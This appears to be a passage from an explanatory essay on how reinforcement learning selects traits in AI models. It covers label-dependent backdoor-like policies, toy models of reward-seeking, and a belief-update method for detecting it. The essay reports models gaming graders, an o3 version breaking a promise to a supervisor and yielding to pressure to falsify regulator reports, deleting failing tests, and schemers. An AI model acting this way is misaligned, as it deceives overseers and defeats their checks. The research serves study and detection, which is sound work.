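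They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 examples, made by combining each of 375 questions with two labels and two characters. The model learned to answer as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. They then applied reinforcement learning on 480 A questions, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The share of answers given as Alice rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The original Gemma model had scored 65.1%, so reinforcement learning had mostly selected between policies rather than taught the model more science.

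The starting figure of 40% looks too high. If Alice gets about 60% of A questions right and Bob refuses them all, an even mixture of the two should score 30%. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the difference to how they measured accuracy. They had the model always choose its most likely next word, which turns a slight preference for one name into a certainty. In preliminary runs that drew words according to their probabilities, accuracy went from 30% to 60%, as expected.

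They also proved that if the component policies stay fixed and only their shares change, the share of every policy that earns less than the best one falls to zero under exact policy gradient. The proof doesn't cover changes to the components themselves, which can happen in a real network because the components share weights. The close match in the experiment suggests that treating them as fixed was a good approximation there, at least for policies the researchers had just installed.

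A more complicated version used six labels. Reinforcement learning on any three of them taught the model to refuse questions with the other three. Another version used the years 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 questions improved the model's performance on that year, but it still did badly on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions fixed 2026 but not 2027. Continuing to train a model like this one after release, a common suggestion for catching bad behaviour, would correct it for the current year's questions but not the next year's.

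The effect didn't depend on explicit names. In one variation, the first policy reasoned in English and the second in Chinese. In another, a reading test and a science test replaced the two labels, and training on either kind of question still harmed performance on the other. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like these, and their model is most useful as a proof that such failures can occur. In an ordinary pretrained model, nobody knows the components or their shares.

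### Why varied training might favour a general motive

Barzdukas and colleagues' policies depended on the label, whereas reward-seeking can work on almost any task. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from 2026, explores when that generality would let reward-seeking take over even if it starts out rare.

The model sorts every attempt at a task into two groups. In one, the agent reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In the other, it uses *local skill*, meaning whatever works on that task without any thought of reward. Each group's success rate improves only with practice in that group, at a speed called its *learnability*. Both groups can eventually reach a perfect success rate, so reward-seeking has no permanent advantage.

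When training uses a single task, reward-seeking can prevail over local skill in two ways. It can start with a higher success rate and become common before local skill improves enough to match it, or it can start with the same success rate and improve faster.

Adding tasks can change which solution training finds, because learning on one task can *transfer* to another. If the habit of thinking about reward transfers well and local skills don't, every task strengthens the habit, while each local skill improves only through its own task.

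We can estimate this roughly with the earlier formula for shortcuts. Suppose that attempts that reason about reward succeed 20 percentage points more often at first, and that this lead shrinks steadily to zero over 100 steps. If they start as 0.1% of all attempts, training on one task raises their share only to about 0.102%. But if the developer trains on 51 such tasks in parallel, and each adds its full update to the same habit, their share reaches half before the lead disappears. If they start at 0.01%, reaching half takes 501 tasks.

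Ten times rarer therefore means about ten times as many tasks, so the boundary is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Physics of RL* found a nearly straight boundary in its fuller model. It also simulated tasks that differed in difficulty and in how similar they were to one another. Reward-seeking still became more likely as task variety increased, provided it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

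The argument depends mostly on those two conditions. Thinking about the grader may give no advantage on a task where the reward is accurate and the honest method works. Some ordinary skills also transfer very well, and a reader of the post gave arithmetic as an example. Varied training would also favour learning to plan and check work, which could improve a model's performance on every task without the model thinking about reward.

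The toy model has other simplifications, most of which its author lists. It assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, although knowing how to program helps with both. Correcting this would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. Another reader wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking only adds reasoning to a local skill that the agent needs anyway, that reasoning may not be worth learning.

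### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Trait Selection Decomposition is a framework for measuring such pressures in real training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research published it in December 2026 with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They checked it across several reinforcement-learning set-ups and models. The framework lets people use measurements to test arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

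The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The example with 51 tasks suggests why the amount of computing need not matter. If the developer divides the same training among 51 tasks, each local skill improves 51 times more slowly, so the lead lasts 51 times as long. The habit still reaches the same share if the run lasts the 5,100 steps this takes.

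A yes-or-no trait's change in frequency is also what the Price equation describes, so the two have the same subject. The Price equation takes the growth of each candidate as given, whereas a forecast has to say where that growth comes from. For one small step of policy gradient, basic calculus gives

$$\Delta\rho \approx \eta\sum_e \nabla\rho\cdot\nabla J_e$$

where $\rho$ is the trait's frequency, $\eta$ is the step size and $J_e$ is the expected reward in environment $e$. The dot product is positive when the changes to the weights that raise the reward in that environment also make the trait more common. Each environment contributes a term, so training on one task can spread a trait that appears on another.

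Under policy gradient, checking only whether a trait correlates with reward can mislead, although it would be easier. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, using method A (30% of attempts) or method B (20%), and fails in five different ways (10% each). Method A and three of the failures involve a cheerful tone, so 60% of successes and 60% of failures are cheerful, and cheerfulness has no correlation with reward. Replicator dynamics would leave it at 60%. One policy-gradient step of size 1 raises it to about 60.7%, and further steps keep raising it, because policy gradient strengthens the more common successful method more. The Price equation still holds, but an answer's growth depends on how common it was as well as on its reward.

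### Telling reward-seekers from honest workers

To test a forecast about reward-seeking, we must be able to recognise reward-seeking, which is hard. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a reward-seeker looks just like an honest model whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Models sometimes state their reasoning about a grader. In one test, a late version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a block of data that seemed to be there by accident described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model can also act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, and it may distrust claims that appear in a prompt.

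Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented papers, news articles and textbook passages that treated a claim, such as "graders reward list comprehensions", as established fact. (A list comprehension builds a list in the programming language Python with less code than a for-loop.) A model that then writes more list comprehensions might be seeking reward, but it might also have concluded that users like them, or simply have read about them a lot.

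To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and another authority wanted for-loops, and the other learned the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. They then measured

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

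where $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is what the grader prefers and $D$ is what the other authority prefers. If the first copy writes comprehensions in 70% of cases and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points. A general liking for comprehensions would raise both figures and leave the gap unchanged.

On three neutral points of coding style, the grader gap rose from early to late versions of o3. When two authorities other than the grader conflicted, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero, so training hadn't simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

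The researchers then gave the model a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one evaluation, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The model's beliefs about the grader had much more influence on whether a late version of o3 broke the promise than on whether an early version did. The same was true in a second evaluation, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. A late version could therefore look honest because it expected graders to reward honesty, and a good result would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects them to reward something else.

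Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew better. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to game its rewards. That version's gap for comprehensions averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to game its rewards less strongly. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter.

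These checks are fairly convincing evidence that the measure detects whose wishes a model follows, but the measure can't show why the model follows them. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants approval in order to protect another goal, so the measure doesn't separate reward-seekers from schemers. It could help identify a model with a mixture of narrow drives, which shouldn't respond much to new information about graders unless following graders is one of those drives.

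The o3 results also come from a single training run. In December 2026, researchers looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, and did not find it. Such training therefore does not always produce the effect, which may depend on the model or on the kind of reinforcement learning it received.

The method may become less reliable if developers start to use it often. A reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' post about the work, asked whether the method works partly because models haven't yet learned to distrust documents of this kind. In reply to a related question, the researchers said they had done little to explore how widely the method applies.

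### What a capable agent has to know

An agent's motives are hard to predict partly because many different motives can produce the same behaviour. Predicting what the agent must know may be easier, since some tasks are impossible without certain information.

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result of this kind for agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals that take many steps, in an environment with a finite number of states that they can fully observe. If such an agent's probability of achieving each goal is close to the best possible, its choices contain an approximate model of how the environment works. An observer can recover that model by giving the agent suitable goals and watching what it does.

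For example, suppose pressing a switch opens a door 30% of the time. For its next 100 presses, the agent must choose between the goal of the door opening at most $k$ times and the goal of it opening more than $k$ times. A perfect agent chooses whichever is more likely, so it prefers "more than $k$" when $k$ is 29 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 30. By trying different values of $k$, the observer learns that the probability is about 0.3, even if the agent cannot state it.

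Even an agent that is sure to achieve only half the best possible success rate must switch somewhere between 28 and 32, so the estimate is off by at most about 0.02. With a single press, however, its choice would reveal only that the door opens less than half the time. Long goals therefore require more precise knowledge, and Richens and colleagues showed that agents with only immediate goals don't need such a model.

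The evolved robots fit this result. Nolfi's cylinder-finding robot did its task without a map, but it had only one goal, and its four rules would have been useless for any other. Gigliotta and Nolfi's maze robot developed something like a map because its task required one. The theorem covers a far more flexible agent than either robot, though.

It also limits the argument from simplicity. A score for one narrow task can favour a trick that uses a single sensor. As training demands success on more goals, the remaining solutions need more of the relevant knowledge, however much the learner favours short descriptions. The theorem leaves open how a network stores that knowledge. The model of the environment could be spread through the whole policy, with no separate part that an engineer could identify.

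It also doesn't show what the agent will use the knowledge for. A helpful assistant, a reward-seeker and a schemer would need much the same understanding of the world to manage the same range of tasks. A capable language model may well have to understand people, including its developers, to do its job, but that requirement doesn't favour one motive over another.

### How far a forecast can go

Suppose a developer wants to know whether training a language model on coding tasks will teach it to delete failing tests. A sensible first step is to sample answers from the starting model and count how many delete a test. If none of 10,000 do, the true rate is probably below 0.03%. But 1,000 training steps with 512 answers each would produce 512,000 answers, and at a rate of 0.03%, about 150 of them would delete a test. Training could therefore easily find the behaviour even if it never appeared in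 the developer's sample.

If the behaviour does appear in the sample, the developer can predict fairly confidently whether it will become more or less common early in training by measuring how often it occurs and how often the checker rewards it. The earlier experiments on loopholes in a flawed AI judge support this. The timing is much less certain, because it depends on chance in the first few samples and on how far the behaviour spreads between tasks.

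It is also reasonable to expect a larger and more varied set of tasks to favour general strategies, but one can be only moderately confident that reward-seeking will be among them. The theory supports this forecast under particular assumptions about advantage and transfer. The trend in o3 is consistent with it, but the result from Olmo 3 is not. The developer could improve the forecast by training on a few tasks separately and measuring how much the habit of thinking about the grader spreads to the others.

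It is hard to predict whether the finished model would scheme, because rewards can't separate a schemer from an honest model that behaves identically in training, and nobody has measured how often either motive occurs in the starting model. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats motives as features inside the network that lie between its inputs and its choice of words, so measuring them directly may become possible. Until then, a figure such as Carlsmith's 25% is a considered personal judgement, and the choice of measure can raise or lower it substantially.
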